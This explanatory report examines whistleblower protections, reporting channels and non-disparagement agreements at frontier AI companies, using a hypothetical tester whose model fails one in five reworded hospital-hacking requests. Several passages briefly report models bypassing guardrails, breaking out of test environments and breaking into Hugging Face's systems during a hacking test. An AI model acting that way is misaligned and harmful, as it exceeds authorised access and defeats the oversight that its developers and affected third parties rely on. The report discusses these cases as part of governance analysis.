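# Whistleblower protection and stakeholder engagement in AI companies

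## Why AI companies need to hear from employees and outsiders

Whistleblowing means an insider telling someone who may be able to act, inside or outside the organisation, about wrongdoing or danger. Stakeholder engagement covers the organised ways people affected by a company's decisions inform or influence them. Both matter at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Executives decide what to train and release, but other people have much of the knowledge about what could go wrong, such as the engineer who ran a test or staff at a hospital whose computers a model might help someone attack.

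In a hypothetical case, a tester at a frontier AI company is checking a new model two weeks before launch. The model should refuse to help anyone break into a hospital's computers, but she finds that it complies with about one in five reworded requests. Her manager thinks the protection is good enough, and the launch date stands. The company's safety framework (its published rules for testing and limiting dangerous models) calls for "adequate" safeguards but doesn't set a maximum failure rate. No statute sets one either, so the company is breaking no law. The tester believes the model is about to launch with weak protection against misuse, and perhaps five people know the failure rate.

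### What staff can see

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the risks are. They added that companies then had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with civil society.

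That is less true now. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), a company generally has 15 days to tell state regulators when unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control over it, leads to injury or damage, and 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The tester's finding would trigger neither deadline, because it comes from a test before release and nobody has been hurt yet.

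*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models, for example, bypassed guardrails or broke out of test environments. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes had caused no known real-world harm. It is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it does suggest that little of the record was public.

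Regulators, like the public, can depend on press coverage to learn what happens inside an AI company. In July 2026, OpenAI staff were testing their models' hacking skills when the models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which state attorneys general sent the following month, introduces its description of the test with the words "based on public reporting".

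Staff also see the deadlines for safety testing, while someone outside the company sees only a release date and a safety report and has little way of telling how hurried the work was. In 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's models said that they had six months with GPT-4 and found some concerning capabilities only after two. For a later model, o3, the testing time was under a week, according to TechBriefly (2025). Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". More recently, some testers told reporters that they now get days where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A capability that takes two months to find probably won't turn up in a week, unless testing methods have improved a great deal.

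It is harder still for outsiders to tell when a company departs from its safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently over long periods. It said this model had shown no such ability in proxy tests, and that "internal expert judgments" confirmed the result. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project had to argue from published documents. Only people at OpenAI could report whether the internal experts agreed with one another and how confident they were.

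The main argument for protecting insiders who speak up is that they know things outsiders cannot easily learn. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says whistleblowing is probably the only way for the public, regulators or even other AI workers to learn whether a company applies its voluntary standards. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a campaign group, argued in *Call on AI companies* that employees are often the first, and possibly the only, people in a position to spot a safety shortcut. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that trade secrecy and copyright keep crucial information out of view. It also reports that whistleblowers have been particularly effective against corporate wrongdoing because insiders know so much more than anyone else.

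The most recent evidence concerns unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that the company had already delayed training a recent model. The unnamed sources can't show what share of the staff holds this view, but they do establish that there was serious disagreement.

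An insider's knowledge has gaps too. The hypothetical tester may not know that another team monitors accounts and would catch most of the attackers her test let through. Transformer acknowledged that executives also have reason to fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Her finding is therefore a reason for someone with a wider view to investigate before launch, but not necessarily a reason to give her a veto.

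### Where a concern can go

The tester makes an internal report if she goes to a more senior manager, the compliance team, a hotline or the board. She makes an external report if she goes to a regulator, a legislature or another outside authority. Going to the press or publishing the matter herself is public disclosure, which the law usually protects less. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article has worked extensively with whistleblowers and observed that they usually reach the press last, after raising the concern informally more than once and then trying an official channel. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts a similar order if an adequate anonymous process exists, but argues that employees should stay free to go to the public if there is none.

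She also has to decide who will know that the report is hers. If she reports anonymously, she withholds her name even from the recipient, whereas in a confidential report the recipient knows who she is and limits who else does. When only five people know a fact, such as the one-in-five figure, her manager can probably guess who reported it even if the report is anonymous. A vaguer report would hide her better but give an investigator less to check. She can avoid that trade-off by reporting confidentially, but only if she trusts the recipient.

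The tester risks retaliation, which is harmful treatment for raising a concern and ranges from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report misconduct, illegal activity or other wrongdoing. They noted that many such laws focus on violations of the law, but a company might break no law by releasing a model against its own safety policy. SB 53 has since narrowed this gap by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It doesn't obviously help the tester, because her company can say that its safeguards are "adequate". The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that some statutes also cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and her protection may depend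 on wording like that.

### Exit, voice and silence

People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave, or they can object and press for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and his terms are now standard. Loyalty makes some people stay and object even when they could easily leave.

Voice gives leaders more information than exit does. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment of Hirschman fifty years on, stresses that voice tells leaders where they have gone too far and what needs to be done. If the tester resigns for "personal reasons", the company learns nothing about hospitals from the resignation. Hirschman also thought that exit weakens voice, since the people who leave are often those who would have complained loudest. His example was public schools, where officials might welcome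 the drop in complaints once dissatisfied parents had moved their children elsewhere. Similarly, an AI company could hear fewer objections in launch meetings because its most worried safety staff have left.

One early critic, Barry, objected that Hirschman had treated two separate decisions as one: whether to leave and whether to speak. The tester can therefore object and stay, object and leave, leave quietly, or stay and keep quiet.

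Scholars disagree about when speaking up influences those in power. In Clark, Golder and Golder's 2017 formal model, a government gives way only if it needs the citizen to stay and the citizen has a viable option to leave. Applied to an AI company, this would mean that management listens to a star researcher with an offer from a rival but not to a contractor with no other prospects. Schoppa accepts that being able to leave easily gives people power but thinks the model leaves out how groups form. People with no way out have the strongest reason to organise, so leaders should be responsive when leaving is very easy or nearly impossible, and least responsive in between. Many AI employees are plausibly in that middle group, because their skills are in demand but leaving can cost them valuable future payouts.

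Staying silent takes little effort. Hirschman later explained that he had assumed exit generally demands nothing of people, whereas voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. He thought this reasoning was sound for normal times, but said the American protests after the invasion of Cambodia had reminded him that there are exceptions. Researchers now study silence as a behaviour in its own right. Peng (2026) defines employee silence as the intentional withholding of ideas, concerns or information relevant to work. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, drawing on a 2014 review of the field, distinguishes this from having nothing to say. An executive in a quiet launch meeting can't tell whether employees are withholding concerns or have none.

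Two reasons for silence recur in this research: fear of the consequences of speaking up, and futility, the expectation that nothing will change. CIPD's *Employee voice* gives both as reasons why people say nothing even when their employer offers them a channel, and Dalhousie University's *Silence speaks volumes* (2024) calls them the two main motives. Futility may well be more common. In a 2009 Cornell survey, 26% of respondents said they had withheld information about problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile, against 20% who feared personal consequences. In a separate study of a large multinational, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear. Both findings come from a Harvard Business Review article, as cited in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015). SIOP's *The Bridge*, a research summary for practitioners, draws on newer studies and also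 suggests that futility is more common.

None of this research looked at AI companies, and some of it concerns suggestions for improvement, which are safer to make than an objection to a launch. Fear could easily matter more for someone with a large financial stake in the company. But if futility matters even half as much as these surveys indicate, a promise not to retaliate solves only part of the problem. If the tester watched a colleague warn about the previous model and get no answer, she may feel perfectly safe and still not bother to speak up. Employees who already think their executives are out of touch have a similar reason to keep quiet. Hirschman was optimistic about this. According to Public Books' *Listen Closely*, he assumed that firms and governments would heed what they heard.

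### What outsiders add

The tester knows how often the model's protection fails, but she probably doesn't know how many hospitals run outdated software or what happens on a ward when the records system goes down. Hospital staff know these things, and a company might learn from them through stakeholder engagement, such as a public consultation, an expert panel or direct talks with the people its product affects.

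Bommasani and colleagues argue that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify a technology's harms, and that developers alone are "simply inadequate" at fully understanding a technology as new and complex as AI. Independent evaluators also outnumber any internal team, come from a wider range of backgrounds, and have no commercial ties to the developer.

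Stakeholder engagement and whistleblowing both bring decision-makers information they may not want, especially close to a launch, and their effect depends on whether anyone has to respond. A hospital association's submission or a tester's hotline message can go unread. Even a modest duty would change this, such as requiring a named executive to answer each one in writing before release.

Outsiders also have reason to fear speaking out. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that companies give testers access to unreleased models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Terms of service can also deter independent researchers, who risk a ban for exposing flaws. Bommasani and colleagues recount that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for such work.

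When an AI company consults outsiders, it usually chooses both whom to invite and what to ask. Hospital staff, for example, can't comment on a weakness that nobody has told them about, so consultation is a poor substitute for an insider who is willing to speak.

### Cultural governance

Cultural governance means control through norms and expectations. People act in a certain way because colleagues and managers treat it as normal, whatever the written rules require. The most important part here is speak-up culture, the shared expectation among staff that raising a concern is normal, safe and likely to lead to action.

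Norms can keep people quiet even when no one threatens them. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers James Detert and Amy Edmondson, who found that reluctance to speak is sometimes less like sharp fear than "a sense of inappropriateness". The tester may have a kind manager and a working hotline, but if people on her team don't raise problems this late, she will feel that she is the one behaving badly. Staff pick up such norms from small events, like what happened to the last person who delayed a launch. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* repeats a source's claim that in 2024 OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the safety team had run its tests. If that is right, the team could guess which result the company expected.

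A written ban on retaliation gives the tester something to cite, and a deadline for replies makes it obvious when managers ignore her. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic was preparing to publish its own when Transformer wrote about the subject. But employees may not expect protection or a reply even when the rules promise both, which is presumably why *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks for an anonymous process and, as a separate commitment, "a culture of open criticism".

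A company's documents can show that employees have a channel for reporting concerns without showing whether they feel able to speak up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% on its criterion for a strong speak-up culture, based on a passage in Microsoft's framework about reporting channels with protection from retaliation and an option for anonymity. A tester at a company with the same passage in its framework could still decide not to raise a worrying test result in a meeting after seeing how colleagues react when someone mentions a delay.

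## How a concern travels inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for handling employees' safety concerns. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. It published a three-page policy that October, after a controversy over the agreements it had asked departing staff to sign. In January 2026 it replaced that policy with a 13-page version. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. OpenAI's policy covers nearly every kind of wrongdoing, while Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's safety framework.

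Neither company appears to have replaced these versions. OpenAI (2026) still linked to the January text from its announcement in July, and Anthropic still linked to the February one on 2 December.

### What people can report at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) opens its reporting channels to employees, interns, agents, contract workers and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contract workers should go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The policy covers former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law protects them along with job applicants, suppliers and shareholders.

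Employees don't need proof. A reasonable belief is enough, and people lose protection only for reports they know to be false or misleading.

The next step depends on whether OpenAI treats the matter as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. Misconduct means breaking a law, regulation or company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include weak protection against known misuse, gaps in red-teaming (testing a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave) and failure to follow the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

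The two categories overlap, because even an accidental departure from the Preparedness Framework can be misconduct as well as a safety concern. Breaking a company policy on AI safety counts as misconduct if it is intentional, but breaking a law is misconduct regardless of intent, and departing from a published framework can violate California's SB 53. An employee who thinks OpenAI has departed from its framework therefore has reason to describe this as a possible violation of the law, because OpenAI promises more to people who report misconduct.

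| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to take it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary work discussions, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| What reviewers try to establish | Whether anyone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
| Who reviews it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
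| Acknowledgement | Target of 2 business days | No deadline |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Word that the review has ended, with no deadline |
| Board committee that may hear | Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are | Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate" |

A misconduct investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and works with "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline, so managers have a say even on this more formal route. In cases about retaliation, harassment or discrimination, OpenAI may contact the person who raised the concern again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to check for retaliation.

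Compliance and its experts may conclude that a safety concern is about a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people are already involved, in which case the review can end. Otherwise they may pass the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises leadership on risks and safeguards) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

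### Why OpenAI handles safety disagreements separately

OpenAI says that evaluating a safety concern can be a "high context endeavor", so people are often best off raising it in the research, product and launch discussions where the relevant staff are already present. It adds that people can disagree about safety in good faith, so it may not resolve every concern to the employee's complete satisfaction. It describes the extra channels for raising concerns as a way of getting more input into safety decisions.

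These are decent reasons for leaving the decision with technical staff. An investigator can establish whether somebody falsified an expense claim, but deciding whether a failure rate is acceptable requires a judgement about risk that a compliance officer is badly placed to make. These reasons don't explain the lack of a deadline, since OpenAI could leave the judgement with its engineers and still promise the employee an answer before launch. They also don't explain why the check for conflicts of interest appears only among the misconduct steps, when the experts Compliance consults could be the people who approved the launch.

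The January 2026 arrangement is still better than the one before it. Compliance now reviews a safety concern first and can escalate it above the team involved. Under the October 2024 policy, OpenAI (2024) referred concerns about business and policy choices, including launches, to the teams responsible for them, so an objection to a launch could go back to the people running it. That policy set no deadlines for any kind of report and listed the legal team as the contact for questions.

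The change to anonymity protections is more mixed. Employees can report through the Integrity Line without giving a name and still exchange messages with Compliance, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would reveal who they are. The 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report, but the 2026 text omits this rule. OpenAI may have kept it somewhere else, such as an employee handbook, but someone deciding whether to use the Integrity Line can't tell from the policy.

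For confidential reports, OpenAI says it shares names and other details only with a limited number of people who need to know. The EU appendix is stricter and promises that OpenAI will not reveal the reporter's identity to anyone except authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic's *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy* covers suspected breaches of the RSP. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) pointed out in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that other misconduct falls under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published.

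This limit also means the channel's scope changes whenever Anthropic rewrites the RSP. Versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 took effect in the ten weeks from 29 April to 8 July 2026. An employee who noticed a problem in May and reported it in July might have had to work out which version the company had breached.

Anthropic wrote the December 2025 policy for employees and board members, though AIWI read it as also accepting reports from research partners and the outside organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. People could report anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside company. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the RSP. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held that role at the time. Reports about the officer's own behaviour went to the company's president instead.

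The February 2026 version distinguishes informal outreach from a formal report, gives the reporter a choice of recipient and provides for quarterly updates to the board. Informal outreach suits an employee who isn't sure whether something is a breach and wants to ask before accusing anyone. But an informal answer may settle the matter and leave little record. The choice of recipient matters most to someone who has no complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer but doubts that he will be impartial. Under the December rules, as AIWI described them, that person had no obvious alternative.

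The clearest difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is that Anthropic's directors get quarterly updates, while the safety committee of OpenAI's board hears of a concern only if somebody decides to send it there.

Anthropic staff probably also have a channel for a wider range of concerns. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said that its then unpublished policy covered credible safety concerns that might not break a specific rule, pressure to suppress safety concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or the public. That scope is much broader than the RSP's, but outsiders can't compare the answers with the policy's text. For people outside the company, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an email address for users who find safety problems and paid programmes for people who find security flaws.

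### The tester's report at OpenAI

Suppose the tester from the hospital example works at OpenAI, and her manager has accepted the one-in-five failure rate two weeks before launch. She has already raised her concern through ordinary discussion at work, the channel OpenAI prefers, and it could easily stop there because many people would take the manager's answer as final. OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to pause and consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it was, OpenAI tells them, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. This is sensible general advice, but it also gives a hesitant tester a reason to drop the matter.

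If she goes on to write to the Integrity Line, Compliance has to classify her report. Nobody has clearly broken a rule, so Compliance will almost certainly classify it as a safety concern and won't open an investigation.

Compliance and its experts then look at who is making the launch decision and what they know. If the executive who approved the launch doesn't know the failure rate, the decision was based on insufficient information by OpenAI's own standard, and Compliance has good grounds to escalate. So she would do better to write "the person who approved this hasn't seen the one-in-five figure" than "the safeguards are inadequate". But if the executive saw the figure and accepted it, Compliance can close the matter even if the decision was bad.

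She could also run out of time before the launch. Compliance has no deadline for safety concerns, and the policy has no rule that pauses a launch during a review. Even the 30-day limit for an update on a misconduct report would expire about two weeks after release. If Compliance closes the review and she still disagrees, the policy gives her no appeal and no way to go to the Safety and Security Committee herself. She would be free to go to a regulator without telling OpenAI first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if she does so in good faith.

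### The tester's report at Anthropic

At Anthropic she would first have to say how the company had breached the RSP. Anthropic describes the RSP as focused on catastrophic risks and only one part of its approach to safety. A break-in at a single hospital would probably not count as a catastrophe, but a model that helps thousands of attackers might.

Her best argument may concern the risk reports that Anthropic has committed to publishing under the RSP, which assess the overall level of risk and explain whether Anthropic believes a model's benefits justify it. If the report for this model assumed that the model refuses nearly all requests to attack a hospital, her test result would contradict it, and she could argue that the company hadn't assessed the risk properly. If the report already gave the one-in-five figure and called it acceptable, she would be disagreeing with Anthropic's judgement,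 which is much harder to present as noncompliance. Her noncompliance report could then fail at the first step, and she would have to rely on the company's other policies.

Since she can't be sure, she might start by asking colleagues informally. One could tell her, for example, that account monitoring will catch most attackers. That might be a good answer, or the colleague might be reassuring her without having checked. If she accepts it, she probably won't raise the concern again.

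A formal report would be harder to overlook, but it could still go to an executive who wants the launch to proceed. The directors would probably learn of her report only after the model was public, because they are updated quarterly. If the updates come at regular intervals, the chance that one falls within a given two-week period is about 15%.

OpenAI's system would be more likely to accept her concern, because it covers weak safeguards whether or not they break a rule. Anthropic's system is better at making sure the board eventually hears about reports, but only those within the system's scope. Neither system guarantees that anyone who can delay the launch will look at her finding beforehand.

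### When the recipient has a stake in the answer

Company lawyers are well placed to handle a report of lawbreaking because they know the law and can act quickly, but they work for the company. The publication Transformer observed that under OpenAI's 2024 policy, reports went through the same legal team that would have to respond on the company's behalf. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to be especially wary when a legal department handles reports, because company lawyers have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government and must act in the company's interest.

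This conflict can also matter if the employee later sues over retaliation, because the company may argue that its lawyers' discussions of her report are privileged, meaning that it doesn't have to hand them over. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) notes that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't make this argument.

OpenAI has reduced the problem by giving Compliance the central role. But employees can still report misconduct to Legal, among other places, and the teams that may lead an investigation include Security and Security Legal. OpenAI also lists leaks to the media and other unauthorised disclosures to third parties as misconduct. An employee who reports a problem may therefore be talking to a team that also investigates leaks, which could make her careful about saying who else she has told.

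At Anthropic, the executive who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, can have a conflict of interest. A report that the company has breached the policy may be a report about his own work, even when it doesn't accuse him of anything. He can probably also fix the problem fastest. A sensible compromise would be to let him respond to the report while someone else decides whether his response is good enough. The president can stand in for him but is also part of management. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls for a more independent process, in which anonymous reports go to the board, to regulators and to an outside organisation with relevant expertise.

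The companies describe their reporting systems as independent. In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all told the Future of Life Institute that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. These were multiple-choice answers, and each company picked the most favourable option. AIWI, which worked from OpenAI's policy, found the system's degree of independence from Legal, HR and executives "ambiguous". OpenAI's answer may well be accurate, but an employee who wants to report a senior executive needs more detail than it gives.

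AIWI also cites figures suggesting that internal reports are risky. In data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, about 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in the agency's documented retaliation cases. Because most employees report internally first, most victims of retaliation would have done so even if internal reports were no riskier than external ones. The gap between 75% and 95% is some evidence of extra risk, but the two figures describe different groups, and a company can't easily retaliate over an external report it doesn't know about.

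### Outside assessments of the policies

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. In January 2026 it found that the new version wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. It credited OpenAI with giving Compliance a larger role, creating a separate category for AI safety concerns and adding deadlines. The credit for deadlines seems a little generous, because they apply only to misconduct, and many of the most important concerns about AI will fall into the safety category instead.

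AIWI can't claim all of the improvement. OpenAI told the group that it had already begun revising the policy before the feedback arrived.

AIWI also found no appeals process and no direct way to escalate a concern when the person who raised it disagrees with the outcome. It found no commitment to measure how well the system works or to report regularly on its use to the board, employees or the public. The text omitted some of the updates and notices that California requires, though AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might provide them in practice.

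The most serious gap may be enforceability. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. A company's promise not to retaliate creates a legal right only if the company says it does and doesn't disclaim it in the employment contract. Even if the tester could identify the exact promise OpenAI had broken, she might have no claim under it and would then need a statute that covered her report. AIWI recommends that employees talk to an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern.

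AIWI initially praised Anthropic for committing to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, which it said no other frontier AI company had publicly done. It had not yet judged the policy's quality. It wanted to know how the RSP channel relates to the unpublished policies, what legal basis Anthropic had for describing internal reports as protected, and which outside partners the policy covers. AIWI also said that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That claim is debatable because SB 53, which has its own requirements for reporting channels, took effect within weeks.

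Karl Koch, one of AIWI's leaders, has since become much more critical of OpenAI. In October 2026, after the company dismissed three safety researchers, his opinion article with two co-authors, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), argued that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers dispute this.

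### Which companies have published

AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. It targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. Only OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy at that point. One of the companies, still unnamed, responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

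AIWI's *AI Companies*, the text of the appeal, grades openness on a scale from 0 to 2. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the rules in enough detail for outsiders to judge them, including deadlines, appeals and guarantees of independence. At Level 2 it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received and what happened to the people who made them. None of the six companies had reached Level 2. AIWI notes that the scale measures only openness, so a company could reach Level 1 with a bad policy.

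AIWI's main argument for publishing whistleblowing policies is that outsiders can't find weaknesses in rules they haven't read. The policies contain no valuable trade secrets, and companies in other industries, such as the chip equipment maker ASML, already publish theirs. AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and found that a large share didn't know about or understand their employer's reporting system. Employees can presumably read the policy on the company's internal network, but if it were public, they could read it at home without anyone at work noticing. One person told AIWI that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, and a former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took the whistleblowing training.

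After Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, four of the six companies had still not published theirs. In late January 2026, AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having published. That is the most recent count, and any of them may have published since.

Whether Google DeepMind has a public whistleblowing policy depends on what counts as one. In the survey, the company said it did, pointing to Google's code of conduct, and added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) nevertheless recorded it as having no public-facing policy. The institute's reading seems fairer, since most of the rules an employee would need are apparently in the internal documents.

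The campaign did not target Microsoft. The short passage on reporting channels in Microsoft's safety framework would reach only Level 0 on AIWI's scale.

AIWI thought the companies with unpublished policies were unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. That is reasonable, but the survey gives some reason to doubt it for Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind said its policy covers misleading statements about AI capabilities and sets out a procedure for investigating retaliation claims, while OpenAI selected neither option.

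The suspicion looks better founded for xAI. xAI told the institute that its policy covers violations of laws and regulations, and it selected none of the other listed kinds of concern, such as breaches of the company's own safety framework. The company allows anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. If the tester worked there, the policy would not cover her finding about the hospital requests, because no law sets a maximum failure rate.

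## How contracts keep employees silent

If the tester gets nowhere inside the company, her next step depends partly on what she has signed. AI companies generally ask new employees to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to share specified confidential information. Some have also asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticize the company, even using only public facts. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't sign.

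### How the terms work together

Suppose the tester resigns after the launch. Her non-disclosure agreement stops her from publishing the one-in-five figure or the requests that got past the model's safeguards. She can still say she thinks the company is careless about misuse, or comment on a news story about a hospital attack. A non-disparagement agreement stops her from doing that too. If it also forbids her to reveal that she signed it, reporters and legislators can't tell whether she has no complaints or isn't allowed to voice them.

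Equity gives employees a reason to sign contracts that keep them silent. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. Vox, a US news site, explained that employees tend to regard vested equity like salary they have already received. But employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell. The company can therefore pressure them by threatening to cancel their equity or leave them out of the next sale.

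### Why a clause can deter people even if no court would enforce it

If the tester's equity is worth $2 million and her lawyer thinks there is a 90% chance that a court would protect it, criticising the company still has an expected cost of $200,000 plus legal fees, while most of the benefit goes to hospitals and patients. She may also be unable to discuss the agreement with former colleagues if it is secret.

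The most relevant research concerns non-compete clauses, which restrict employees from joining a rival. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used survey data on about 11,500 US workers and found that those with non-competes were less likely to change jobs, even in states that don't enforce them. Many gave the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Workers' beliefs about the chance of a lawsuit helped predict whether they had turned down such an offer.

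These are correlations, and taking a new job is different from criticising an old employer. But a new job usually benefits the worker directly, whereas public criticism mostly benefits other people, so an unenforceable clause could easily deter criticism more than it deters job changes.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision had existed since 2019. In April 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed incorporation documents for the holding company that handles employees' equity. According to Vox, under these documents former employees would lose vested equity unless they signed within 60 days a general release giving up legal claims against the company. The documents also let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and choose who could take part in tender offers.

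OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. In return, OpenAI offered only equity they had already earned. Most people signed. In two cases Vox reviewed, the employees had seven days to do so. One employee asked for two more weeks to review the agreement and received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". After another employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers.

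Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, putting at risk nearly $2 million in equity, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets.

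The agreements became widely known on 17 May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described them in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if they refused to sign. The next day Altman apologised, said he had not known about the provision and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.

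Vox published the documents on 22 May. Kwon had signed a separation letter that required people to sign within 60 days to keep their units, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents. Altman had therefore approved the terms he was apologising for, though his signature doesn't prove that he knew about them, because executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, who had since joined Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew.

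OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled any equity offers only limited reassurance, because a company has little need to cancel equity if the threat to do so gets most people to sign.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released a majority of past employees from non-disparagement. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

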